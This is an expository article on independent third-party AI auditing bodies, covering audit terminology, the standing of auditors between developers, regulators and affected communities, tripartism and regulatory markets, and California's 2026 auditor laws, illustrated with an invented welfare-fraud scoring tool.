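# Independent third-party AI auditing bodies and their relations with affected communities

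## What third-party AI auditing is and who takes part in it

Third-party AI auditing is the examination of an AI system, or of a company's practices around one, by an organisation that neither built the system nor runs it. In the broad sense, third-party auditing bodies range from accountancy firms and non-profit laboratories to newspapers, universities and civil-rights groups. Some work under contract and read a company's internal records, while others have only public access and infer how a system behaves from its outputs. All of them report findings that other people rely on, such as a regulator weighing enforcement or someone contesting a decision.

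In an invented example, a software vendor (the developer) sells a tool that scores welfare claims by how likely each is to be fraudulent. A city agency (the deployer) buys the tool and passes the highest-scoring claims to its investigators, who may hold up payment while they ask for documents. The claimant gets a letter that does not mention the score, and most claimants don't know the tool exists. The harm is plausible, since *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the auditing field, lists wrongly denied welfare benefits among the documented harms of automated decision systems.

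### Audit, evaluation, certification and assurance

People in the field often use these words interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it, and verification as the narrower task of confirming whether a particular claim is true.

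The two can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the vendor advertises its tool as 95 per cent accurate. The agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The tool flags 150 of the fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones. It has sorted 9,500 claims correctly, so anyone verifying the vendor's figure would confirm it. An evaluation that looked at the people under investigation would find that 450 of the 600, or three in four, had done nothing wrong.

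ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for testing and certification, defines an audit as gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit begins, and who sets them can affect the result. The benefits tool passes if the agency's contract requires 90 per cent overall accuracy, but fails on the same data if the contract requires that most of the people flagged turn out to have committed fraud. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord and so is no help with the heating element. An auditor could likewise examine only the vendor's data security and find no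 faults, without considering the 450 honest claimants.

Auditing and testing produce evidence. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on that evidence, that the object being assessed meets the requirements. Certification is attestation by a third party. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity does not by itself carry any legal guarantee.

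Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives its readers. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for the most advanced AI systems, though they concede that the top two are not yet feasible. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but at the highest level can rule out any significant deception by the company. Professional services firms also sell AI audits under the name "assurance".

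### First, second and third parties

Reviewers also differ in their relation to what they review, and the standard vocabularies conflict on how to classify it. ISO/IEC sorts reviewers by their interest in the object under review. The first party provides the object, and a consultant working under the provider's control still counts as first-party. A second party has a user's interest in the object, while a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Under this scheme, consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators are second parties because they represent users.

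Costanza-Chock and colleagues sort by contract instead. Employees do first-party audits, contractors do second-party audits, and only someone with no contractual tie to the target is a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, similarly places the "big four" consultancies in the second-party class. Applied to the benefits tool, the two schemes give these answers:

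| Who reviews the benefits tool | By interest (ISO/IEC) | By contract (Costanza-Chock and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own test team | First party | First party |
| A certification firm that the vendor pays but does not control | Third party | Second party |
| A consumer group with no contract | Second party | Third party |
| A consumer-protection regulator | Second party | Third party |
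| A university laboratory with no contract and no stake | Third party | Third party |

People dispute what counts as a "third-party audit" because the label has commercial value. The hiring-software company pymetrics engaged two academics to examine its candidate-screening code, and they published the results at a peer-reviewed conference. When the company marketed the study as a third-party audit, many members of the conference's community objected in an open letter. Costanza-Chock and colleagues note that the company had paid for the work and that several of its employees were co-authors.

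In the broad sense, a third-party auditing body is any organisation outside both the developer and the deployer. This includes certification firms, consumer groups, and commercial audit firms that audit clients under contract, within the scope the contract sets. The definition does not settle how independent each of them is. Bogen offers a better guide to independence by asking whether the company under review controls which systems the auditor examines, what the auditor may ask about them, and how much of what the auditor finds becomes public.

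### Developer, deployer, regulator and the people affected

Four parties have a stake in an audit of the benefits tool, and each sees only part of it. The vendor knows how the tool works, what data went into it and how it did in testing, but may know very little about what happens to a claim after the tool flags it. Brundage and colleagues say an outside audit can help a developer find faults before they become expensive, win the trust of hesitant government customers, gather evidence for use in court and gain an edge in bidding. They also describe how deadlines and market position push a company's safety staff to narrow the questions or sign off early. They are writing about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but the pressures and most of the benefits apply equally to a small vendor. Developers also want their secrets kept. California's Chamber of Commerce and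 three technology associations asked that auditors be required to protect proprietary information, in a letter quoted in *SB 813* (2026), the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditors.

The agency knows its caseload and, if it keeps count, can find out how investigators treat a high score and how many flagged claims prove honest. It usually cannot inspect how the tool works. It wants an audit to provide an expert judgement that it could not afford to produce alone, and some protection if a court later asks whether it took reasonable care. Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), would like buyers in this position to demand an audit report before signing a contract.

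A regulator knows the law and uses audits to establish whether a particular system complies with it. Unlike an auditor, it can usually order a change or impose a penalty, but it is short of technical staff. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly because, they say, governments should not have to supply all the expertise and speed themselves.

The claimants are the affected community in this example. An affected community consists of the people who bear the consequences of an AI system, whether or not they use it or know of it, and the groups through which they act. The investigators are the tool's users, so a vendor that asks its users for feedback will hear from them and not from claimants. Yet a claimant often knows before anyone else that a flag is wrong, because she knows why her income jumped in March or why two families share her address. She cannot see the pattern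 of wrong flags, because she has only her own letter, as does each of the other 449 honest claimants. She probably wants her payment restored and a reason she can dispute, which are different from a finding about error rates.

According to Bogen, commercial developers tend to treat audits as a voluntary way of managing business risk, while public-interest advocates want them to expose wider social effects and give regulators something to enforce. Claimants who do not know about the tool can hardly press for either kind of audit. One of the six recommendations in *Who Audits the Auditors?* is that the law should require organisations to notify people who are subject to an automated decision system.

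### From discrimination tests to auditing institutions

The term "audit" came to AI from both accountancy and social science. *Auditing of AI*, a review by Mökander (2023), dates modern auditing to an 1844 act of the British Parliament that required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Financial auditors work inside the company, which must give them access to its books. In social science, an audit study is a field experiment in which researchers send people who are similar except for one characteristic to apply for a job or a flat, then compare the responses. During the US civil-rights era, social scientists used such studies to test whether employers and lenders were obeying the new laws. In a well-known 2004 study, which did not require the employers' permission, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that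 differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback.

The two traditions still differ in their aims and definitions. Professional audits are meant to produce comfort, a phrase Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, whereas audit studies have often been meant to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. Metaxa defines an AI audit as a way of learning about a system without access to its internals, while Brundage and colleagues define it by deep access to non-public information. Both usages are current, so readers have to check which is meant when they read that someone has audited a system.

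Outside tests of software date back to at least the early 1980s, when airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from search results in SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines had built and supplied to travel agents. They compiled the evidence, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president replied that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. The Board eventually banned the practice. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that Google was 25 per cent more likely to show advertisements suggesting an arrest record beside Black-sounding names than beside white-sounding ones. Penn HCI's course slides on auditing place this result near the start of AI auditing proper. The following year, *Auditing Algorithms*, a conference paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), proposed research methods for detecting discrimination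 on internet platforms, and the academic literature grew from there.

Two audits then made the method famous. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. It found that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants. This is the same kind of error made about the 450 honest claimants in the benefits case, but counted separately by race. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify faces by gender and found them markedly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. NIST had tested face recognition for years without measuring such differences. It then began measuring them and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

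Audits of this sort depend on someone choosing to do them and being able to get the data. Anyone with a set of photographs can test a face classifier that is on sale. To repeat the COMPAS analysis on the benefits tool, a newspaper would need the agency's files on whom the tool flagged and who proved to be honest. Even then, the newspaper could not force the agency to act on the result, and it might never follow up.

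By 2022 researchers had begun to write about AI auditors as much as the systems they audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people in and around the field, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit and only 11 described themselves as third-party auditors. The sample may not be representative, but it suggests that third-party auditors were few. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended, among other things, mandatory audits against clear standards and some form of accreditation for auditors. Raji, Xu and colleagues argued in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that audits would achieve little without sustained attention to the institutions around them. Brundage and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the largest AI developers. They exclude companies that only deploy other people's models, so their scheme would not cover the city agency, and they acknowledge that audits of developers need to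 be accompanied by assessments of how systems behave in particular settings.

The question became practical in 2026. California legislators had written independent audits into one bill after another without getting any of them enacted, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for who may audit and to what standard. In July Illinois enacted yearly audits for the largest AI companies, as PYMNTS reported in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026), and in September California provided for a state register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Three days after California's governor signed, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies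 to confirm that they were really slowing the pace of development. The people who would do this work still have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

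## The place of an auditing body between developers, regulators and the people affected

An auditing body has no place in the usual picture of regulation, in which one party makes the rules and another has to follow them. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) offers a model with three parties: a regulator that makes a rule, a target that has to comply with it, and a regulatory intermediary that works between them to affect what the target does.

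### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

In the benefits example, suppose the state now requires every tool that scores welfare claims to be at least 90 per cent accurate. The regulator that made the rule has no data scientists. The regulator's targets are the vendor and the city agency, and the intermediary is an outside body that compares the tool's flags with what investigators later found.

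Regulators turn to intermediaries for capacities they lack or could build only at greater cost. Abbott and Levi-Faur name four: field staff, expertise, independence, and legitimacy among those concerned. One organisation rarely has them all. A firm that knows scoring software well may have no legitimacy with benefit claimants, while a welfare-rights group that claimants trust may have nobody who can read the vendor's code.

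The intermediary doesn't need a contract with the regulator. A regulator might order the agency to publish how many flagged claims proved honest, expecting journalists and advocacy groups to use the figures against the agency. The model therefore covers licensed firms as well as outsiders with only public access.

Intermediaries also send information back to the rule-maker. If an auditor sees that the benefits tool satisfies the 90 per cent rule but most of the people it flags are honest, the auditor can tell the regulator that the rule uses the wrong measure.

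That influence is open to abuse. Capture usually means that a company dominates its regulator, but a third party creates other possibilities. The vendor can capture the auditor, most simply by paying for the audit and threatening to hire someone else. Auditors can capture the regulator, because they know more than it does. Inspection firms, for example, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because visits cost more, and they urge regulators to write rules that suit desk work. For the benefits tool, that could produce a rule requiring a written fairness policy instead of a count of honest people under investigation. A regulator can also dominate its auditors and use them to appear active. On the other hand, a vendor that wants to escape the rule may now have to win over two organisations, which is harder if they watch each other.

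### The people the rules are for

The three-party model has no separate place for claimants. *The role of beneficiaries in transnational regulatory processes* (Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, 2017) adds a fourth category, beneficiaries, who are the groups whose interests the rules exist to protect. The word is awkward in a welfare case because it can also mean people who receive payments. Here it means claimants, whom the accuracy rule protects whether or not they ever receive a payment.

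Their evidence comes from private schemes that set labour standards for factories and farms, mostly in poorer countries. They had described several of these a year earlier in *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation*, published in Risk & Regulation. Rugmark, a scheme against child labour in carpet-making, gave the affected families no part in setting its rules. Its Indian branch spent about half of its licence income on monitoring and administration and the rest on social programmes such as schools. Parents wanted free schools where the teachers turned up, and they often doubted the value of inspections. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald think that the families would have spent much more on schooling and on replacing lost income if they had been in charge, though nobody can test that. In the Fairtrade system, producers held four of the 13 seats on the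 international board, and their delegates secured a higher minimum price for coffee, which some managers in the consuming countries had initially opposed.

Risk & Regulation cites a study of all 805 factory audits by the Fair Labor Association between 2002 and 2010. Only 5 per cent of the violations that auditors recorded concerned freedom of association, the right to form and join a union, compared with a third of the complaints made through the association's own complaints procedure. The Worker Rights Consortium, which encourages workers to complain and then investigates, was six times as likely to find such violations. Some of this gap must arise because complaints lead investigators to the worst factories, but auditors and workers also seem to have been looking for different things. An auditor of the benefits tool could likewise measure its error rate precisely and miss that payments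 stop for weeks while claimants look for documents.

### Tripartism

Claimants could have a voice in this process and still be unable to do anything about a bad decision. Tripartism is a proposal to give them, or a group acting for them, some of the regulator's powers. Ayres and Braithwaite first described it in *Tripartism* (1991) and give a longer account in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

A study of 96 Australian regulators found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms, rather than prosecute them, when the agencies oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and recruited from the industry. This creates a dilemma, because regulatory capture and bribery also flourish under these conditions.

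Game theory offers an explanation. Suppose the regulator and the firm each score 3 if the firm complies and the regulator is lenient, and 1 if the firm evades the law and the regulator punishes it. Whoever abandons cooperation while the other keeps to it scores 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single encounter, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. If they expect to meet again, each can punish a defection the next time. By a result of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, such tit-for-tat play can sustain cooperation only if the weight that each side gives to the next meeting, relative to the present one, exceeds both of these fractions:

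(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

(5 − 3) / (3 − 0) = 2/3

The weight on future gains is the chance of another meeting multiplied by the ordinary discount on those gains. Inspectors with an even chance of returning fall below the threshold for cooperation. Regulators rotate inspectors to prevent corruption, but rotation also removes the incentive to cooperate because it makes another meeting less likely.

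Tripartism keeps the long relationship between regulator and firm and adds a public interest group to watch it. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. It can therefore act against the firm directly, and can also embarrass a regulator that fails to act. The group need not be high-minded, and Ayres and Braithwaite would let trade unions do the job for workplace safety and suggest that car-rental companies might do it for the quality of cars.

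Under tripartism, a welfare-rights group would receive the regulator's file on the benefits tool, including the finding that 450 of the 600 people flagged were honest. It would attend when the regulator and the agency discussed how high a score should trigger an investigation. If they agreed on a change that left most flags wrong, the group could go to court.

An auditing body in this arrangement could take the seat itself or work for the group that holds it. If it took the seat, a technical organisation would decide which deals were good enough for claimants. Working for the group seems closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, since they warn that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power base and no information. They want the state to give weaker parties real decision-making power and the money to hire competent consultants.

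Firms can capture public interest groups too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the position contestable, so that rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, can replace anyone who is captured. The critique *Self-interest and responsive regulation* rejects this as too optimistic about the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite called their own case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it held.

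The Scholars Strategy Network cites the US Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which regulators judge whether banks meet local credit needs. The Act's standards were broad enough that community groups could help define those needs. Georgetown Law's *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (2025) lists protection against capture as one purpose of public participation, and explores how agencies dealing with harms such as algorithmic discrimination could increase it. Neither source shows what happens when a group of welfare claimants gets a right to prosecute.

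### Four roles an auditing body might have

These theories leave open whom the auditing body works for. It could be a delegate of the regulator, a contractor of the developer, a trustee for the public or a representative of the people affected. The roles differ in loyalty, powers and reporting:

| Role | Whom the body owes loyalty | Where its powers come from | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
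| Delegate | The regulator, within the terms of the rule | A law or designation, which the state can withdraw | The regulator |
| Contractor | The client, within professional standards | The contract | The client, who usually decides what to release |
| Trustee | The public as a whole | A law or charter, or only what anyone can observe | The public, apart from material that the law protects |
| Representative | The claimants, who can instruct and replace it | Whatever claimants themselves may do, such as complain or sue | The claimants first |

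Suppose an audit finds that the tool flagged 450 honest people and missed 50 fraudulent claims. An auditor acting as a delegate applies the 90 per cent rule and reports that the tool complies, perhaps adding a note about the rule. A contractor gives every figure to the vendor, which may then improve the tool or advertise only its 95 per cent accuracy. A trustee publishes both kinds of error, since the public includes taxpayers as well as claimants. A representative publicises the 450 honest people who were flagged and has no duty to mention the 50 missed claims.

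All four could do this work honestly. Problems arise when a body holds one role and readers assume another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes several US laws that combine these roles. California will designate qualified independent verification organisations (IVOs), but its law does not oblige any company to use one. A designated IVO will therefore have the state's approval, like a delegate, but will have to look for clients, like a contractor. Under Connecticut's pilot scheme, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. If someone sues over a wrong flag, the company might then use the auditor's work against them.

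Trustees and representatives are easy to confuse because both may talk to claimants at length. However well an auditing body listens to claimants, it is a trustee unless they can dismiss or overrule it.

### The argument for a third body

One argument for creating an independent auditing body is that affected people cannot show how often an AI system is wrong. A claimant flagged by an agency's system has only her own letter, so someone with access to the agency's records has to count how many people were flagged wrongly.

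The vendor and the agency could collect the figures themselves, but both have reasons not to look very hard. According to Raji and colleagues, internal auditors mostly address the concerns of regulators and customers, and they favour problems that are easy to measure. Companies that make policing software attend more to the police who use it than to the people the police watch. Companies have also reportedly suppressed bad news, including warnings about bias and misinformation from Facebook's own researchers. A developer's figures may still be accurate, but claimants and regulators need a way to check them.

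The argument for independent auditors is that regulators, who would naturally do the checking, lack the capacity. A 2022 bill in the US Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to fill part of this gap. When the Food and Drug Administration assessed medical AI, it largely relied on companies' own tests, which used limited past data.

One reply is that governments should hire more people, since staff shortages follow from budgets, and a public inspectorate has legal powers and answers to elected politicians. Public inspectors already do this kind of work in other fields, such as nursing homes. But Raji and colleagues thought a fully public system was unlikely in the near term, given the scale, expertise and agility that AI demands. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, doubt that the public sector will build the monitoring technology that regulation now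 needs. Kalkar and colleagues also mention salary caps and political interference.

These obstacles are real, but private bodies face the same shortage of people. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. A regulator without technical staff also can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. The shortage is therefore a good reason to add outside auditors, but not to leave the regulator as it is.

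Outside auditors don't yet know how to audit much of AI, though the argument also assumes that they do. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist, and that skill in applying a method does not show that the method measures the right thing. They propose separating the audit criteria that auditors can already measure reliably from those that still lack a method, and adding obligations as the science improves. Auditors would have to disclose when no sound method exists for a question.

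That seems workable for the benefits tool. Once investigations have finished, the share of flagged people who were honest is simple to calculate. It is much harder to learn whether fear of investigation stops eligible people from claiming. But even the simple calculation depends on good records. Kalkar and colleagues note that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside developer to extract data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to supply credible, complete and timely figures, which hampered the audits that followed.

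Even if competent outside auditors exist, legislators may treat audits as a substitute for regulation. The investor Kai-Fu Lee suggested in 2021 that outside watchdogs, modelled on environmental, social and governance (ESG) audits of companies, could work "perhaps even better than regulations". Raji and colleagues see ESG audits as a warning, because vague standards let companies obtain certificates while changing little. An auditor can report that 450 honest people were investigated, but somebody else has to order the agency to stop or to repay them. A regulator that leaves auditing to private firms for years may also lose the staff it would need to take the work back. So the argument supports a third body only where its findings go to someone with the legal power to act on them.

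### What audit systems in other fields have in common

Other industries have tried many versions of third-party auditing. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields including finance, environmental protection, transport and health care. They looked at how each system's audit targets and scope are chosen, how auditors are kept independent, what access and legal protection they have, what professional standards apply, and what happens after the audit.

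Nearly all the audit systems had specific standards. Auditors of organic farms, for example, follow a federal definition of "organic". But an auditor asked whether the benefits tool is "biased" could spend months on the question without satisfying anyone. Raji and colleagues recommend starting from existing law, for example by checking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act.

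Every system also gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Outside auditors of AI often have no such access, which Raji and colleagues judged the most serious weakness in the field. Auditors with only partial access can still miss serious problems. In one study of factory audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers, managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand, and the auditors missed several major violations.

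Every system in which the audited company chose and paid its auditor required accreditation. That is sensible, but accreditation alone may not be enough. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool instead of by the firm under audit. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. The evidence for state licensing is weaker. Several studies of accountants, dentists and teachers found no clear gain in quality from stricter licensing. Raji and colleagues therefore lean towards accreditation by a professional body, with some public oversight.

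Public inspectors cannot visit everyone, so they tend to respond to complaints or signs of risk. Complaints can be good evidence. For example, complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems such as bad streets, so a system that relies on complaints may overlook them. It may also overlook welfare claimants who do not know that a tool has scored them.

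Raji and colleagues conclude from the comparison that an audit, whatever its label, may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has little obligation to act on the result. Their survey is selective and mainly American, and they concede that the design features may work only in combination. For example, an auditor with full access may still achieve little if she depends on the company for her next contract.

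### Dividing the work

Kalkar and colleagues respond to the same difficulty by giving the auditor a narrow job and assigning the rest to other organisations. Under their scheme, an IVO checks whether a defined version of a system meets set requirements in a defined use. A finding about the benefits tool in one city would not apply to its use in another city or to next year's version.

Their four principles concern who may do what. Findings are "evidence, not verdicts", so regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them. Those who set the rules do not apply them. Those who apply the rules do not police themselves. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them, which is why companies would pay into a common fund. For the benefits tool, the division of functions would look like this:

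| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Do tools that score welfare claims need an outside audit? | Legislators |
| What must the audit cover? | A standards-setting body |
| Do the test methods measure what they should? | Validation institutions, such as research laboratories |
| Which organisations may do such audits? | A designation and oversight body |
| Are the individual auditors competent? | An accredited certification body |
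| Which organisation does this audit? | The administrator of the common fund |
| How does the tool perform in this city? | The IVO |
| Must the vendor hand over a disputed record? | An arbitration authority |
| Is a contested finding sound? | A panel of other IVOs |
| Must the agency change or stop using the tool? | Regulators and courts |

Separating evidence from verdicts protects the auditor, who need not decide how many wrong investigations a city should tolerate to catch one fraudster. It also protects claimants, since a favourable report would not settle their cases. The separation may be hard to maintain in practice, because each audit would end with a public statement of its overall result, and a busy city official will probably read "meets requirements" as permission to carry on.

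The scheme also needs a lot of institutions, and Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of them do not exist or have no mandate for this work. They would limit IVO audits to systems whose risks justify them, which keeps the cost down, but legislators would still have much to set up before the first audit. All four also have an interest in the proposal, because they belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which would benefit from a larger role for evaluators.

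Kalkar and colleagues involve affected people mainly at the end of an audit. They argue that audits should serve communities as well as companies, and that the choice of auditor should take account of experience with the people affected. But in their list of who needs which evidence, the regulator gets the full report, while communities and the public get the public statement and anonymous, aggregated findings after the evaluation. Under tripartism, a claimants' group would see what the regulator sees and could challenge a deal before it took effect. The four principles don't rule this out, but legislators would have to add it.

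### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark would give private bodies a much larger role. In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business. These regulators could write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations.

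The proposal for regulatory markets responds to two perceived faults in present arrangements. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough, and when governments hand the task to industry standards bodies, private organisations end up making value judgements that should be left to elected bodies. Regulatory markets would leave those judgements with the government. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, distinguishes the idea from self-regulation on this basis.

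The state might require that at least half of the people the benefits tool flags turn out to have committed fraud. The city agency would choose a licensed private regulator, which might build software to sample the agency's decisions every week. A competing regulator might find a cheaper way to reach the same target. If a private regulator's clients kept missing the target, the state could take away its licence.

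This arrangement conflicts with two of Kalkar and colleagues' principles. The private regulator would both write and apply detailed rules, and it would depend on income from companies that could switch to another regulator. Raji and colleagues cite research on car inspections showing that owners who can choose an inspector choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit the private regulators and set rules that keep competition fair. They also accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case. Clark works at Anthropic, which could be one of the regulated companies.

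Their safeguard works only if the state can measure outcomes without relying on the private regulator or its client. This is difficult in the benefits case because the agency's own investigators decide who was honest. Some claimants will give up when the letter asks for documents they cannot find. If the agency records them as fraudulent, the tool's results look better, and a private regulator that wants to keep the contract has little reason to ask what happened to them.

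## What an auditing body is charged to examine

If an agency records claimants as fraudulent when they give up, an auditor can discover this only by finding out what happened to them after the tool flagged them. Her mandate determines whether she may look into that and whether anyone has to act on what she finds. Five questions define a mandate: who sets the scope, to whom the auditor owes a duty, what she may compel, what standard she applies, and what follows from her finding.

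### The same tool under three mandates

An audit firm hired by the vendor examines what the contract covers, which might be only the advertised accuracy figure. The firm owes its duty to the vendor and sees what the vendor agrees to show it. Professional rules stop an honest firm from signing a false statement, but they don't require it to examine anything outside the contract, and the vendor doesn't have to act on the report.

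A regulator, such as a state civil-rights agency, takes its scope from legislation and chooses its own cases. It has a duty to the public, can usually demand records and testimony, and applies the law. If it finds a violation, it can order a change or go to court. But its scope is also limited, since a law against discrimination may not cover a tool that wrongly flags people of every group at the same high rate.

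A designated auditing body falls between the two, depending on the law under which it is designated. Under a strong law, the legislature would require a yearly audit of any tool that scores welfare claims, a published standard would require the auditor to count the claims the tool wrongly flags, and the vendor and the agency would both have to open their records. The body could not order the agency to do anything, but its report would go to a regulator that could. Under a weak law, designation certifies only that the body is competent, and the contract determines everything else.

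| Question | Audit firm | Regulator | Designated auditing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The client, in the contract | Legislators, and the regulator when it chooses cases | The law or the designating authority, though some laws leave it to the contract |
| To whom does it owe a duty? | The client | The public | The client, and whichever authorities or readers the law names |
| What may it compel? | Only what the contract promises | Records, testimony and often inspections | Whatever the law makes the company hand over, which may be nothing |
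| What standard does it apply? | One that the client accepts | The law | A legal requirement or a recognised standard |
| What follows from its finding? | The client decides | Orders, penalties or court action | A certificate or a report on which others may act |

One weak answer can undo several strong ones. Access to every file in the agency achieves little if the standard is still overall accuracy.

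The scope can also shrink once work has started. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose that an IVO record a plan before testing begins. The plan would name the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it may affect and the evidence needed. The IVO would have to justify any later changes and list in the final record whatever the review left out. A vendor could still exclude from the audit the claimants who gave up, but the record would show readers that they were excluded.

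### California's two laws

SB 813, one of two laws on AI auditors that California enacted on 9 September 2026, covers the designation of IVOs. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how to apply, how it will judge applicants, and how it can suspend or end a designation. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. Grounds for suspension include false statements in an audit report, poor documentation, and lapses in cybersecurity.

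An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, so long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the IVO may still want the company to hire it again the following year.

Because no company has to undergo an audit, SB 813 in effect regulates who may hold the title of IVO and leaves most of the mandate to the contract. It gives IVOs no power to compel anything. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found in any system. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

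The people affected by AI systems have little part in this process. The agency must consult "as appropriate" with any of nine kinds of organisation, including consumer protection, labour and civil society groups, so it could probably meet its duty without speaking to a welfare-rights group. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, but the law reserves no place for anyone who represents claimants.

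An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on 1 July, would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. It reserved one seat for a representative of civil society and another for a representative of workers' legal and economic interests. Businesses that develop or deploy AI would have had two seats, and an academic, the accountancy profession and the Attorney General would have had one each. Under the committee's amendments, the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint the civil society member and a Senate committee would appoint the workers' member, so that the governor would not choose nearly all the members.

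The commission would also have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. Under the advanced standard, an auditor would have assessed whether a system's risks were appropriate given the "affected populations" and the severity of possible harms. Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and both standards. Six days later the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 votes to none.

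Two members out of seven could not have outvoted the rest. A minority can still achieve something, as coffee producers did with four of the 13 seats on Fairtrade's board, but a group that the agency need not consult is weaker than either minority. The bill had already changed greatly by then. A 2025 version would have let the Attorney General designate private certifying bodies for renewable three-year terms. If a certified system injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

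The second law, AB 1405, requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm checking whether the vendor's controls meet a state rule would have to register, but a newspaper testing the tool from outside probably would not.

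An auditor can register without proving its competence. It must list the California laws it works under and any accreditations it holds, but the law does not require any. It must also describe its procedures and explain the basis for any claim that they are accurate. The register carries a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors listed. Once registered, an auditor must assign people who together have the necessary skills, follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and refuse to audit its own work.

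AB 1405 sets stricter requirements for the audit report. The auditor must state the scope, the results and the evidence behind them, and suggest remedies for each deficiency where appropriate. It must also disclose anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any serious gap in its evidence or access. For the benefits tool, this disclosure might show that the auditor never saw the files of people who abandoned their claims. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

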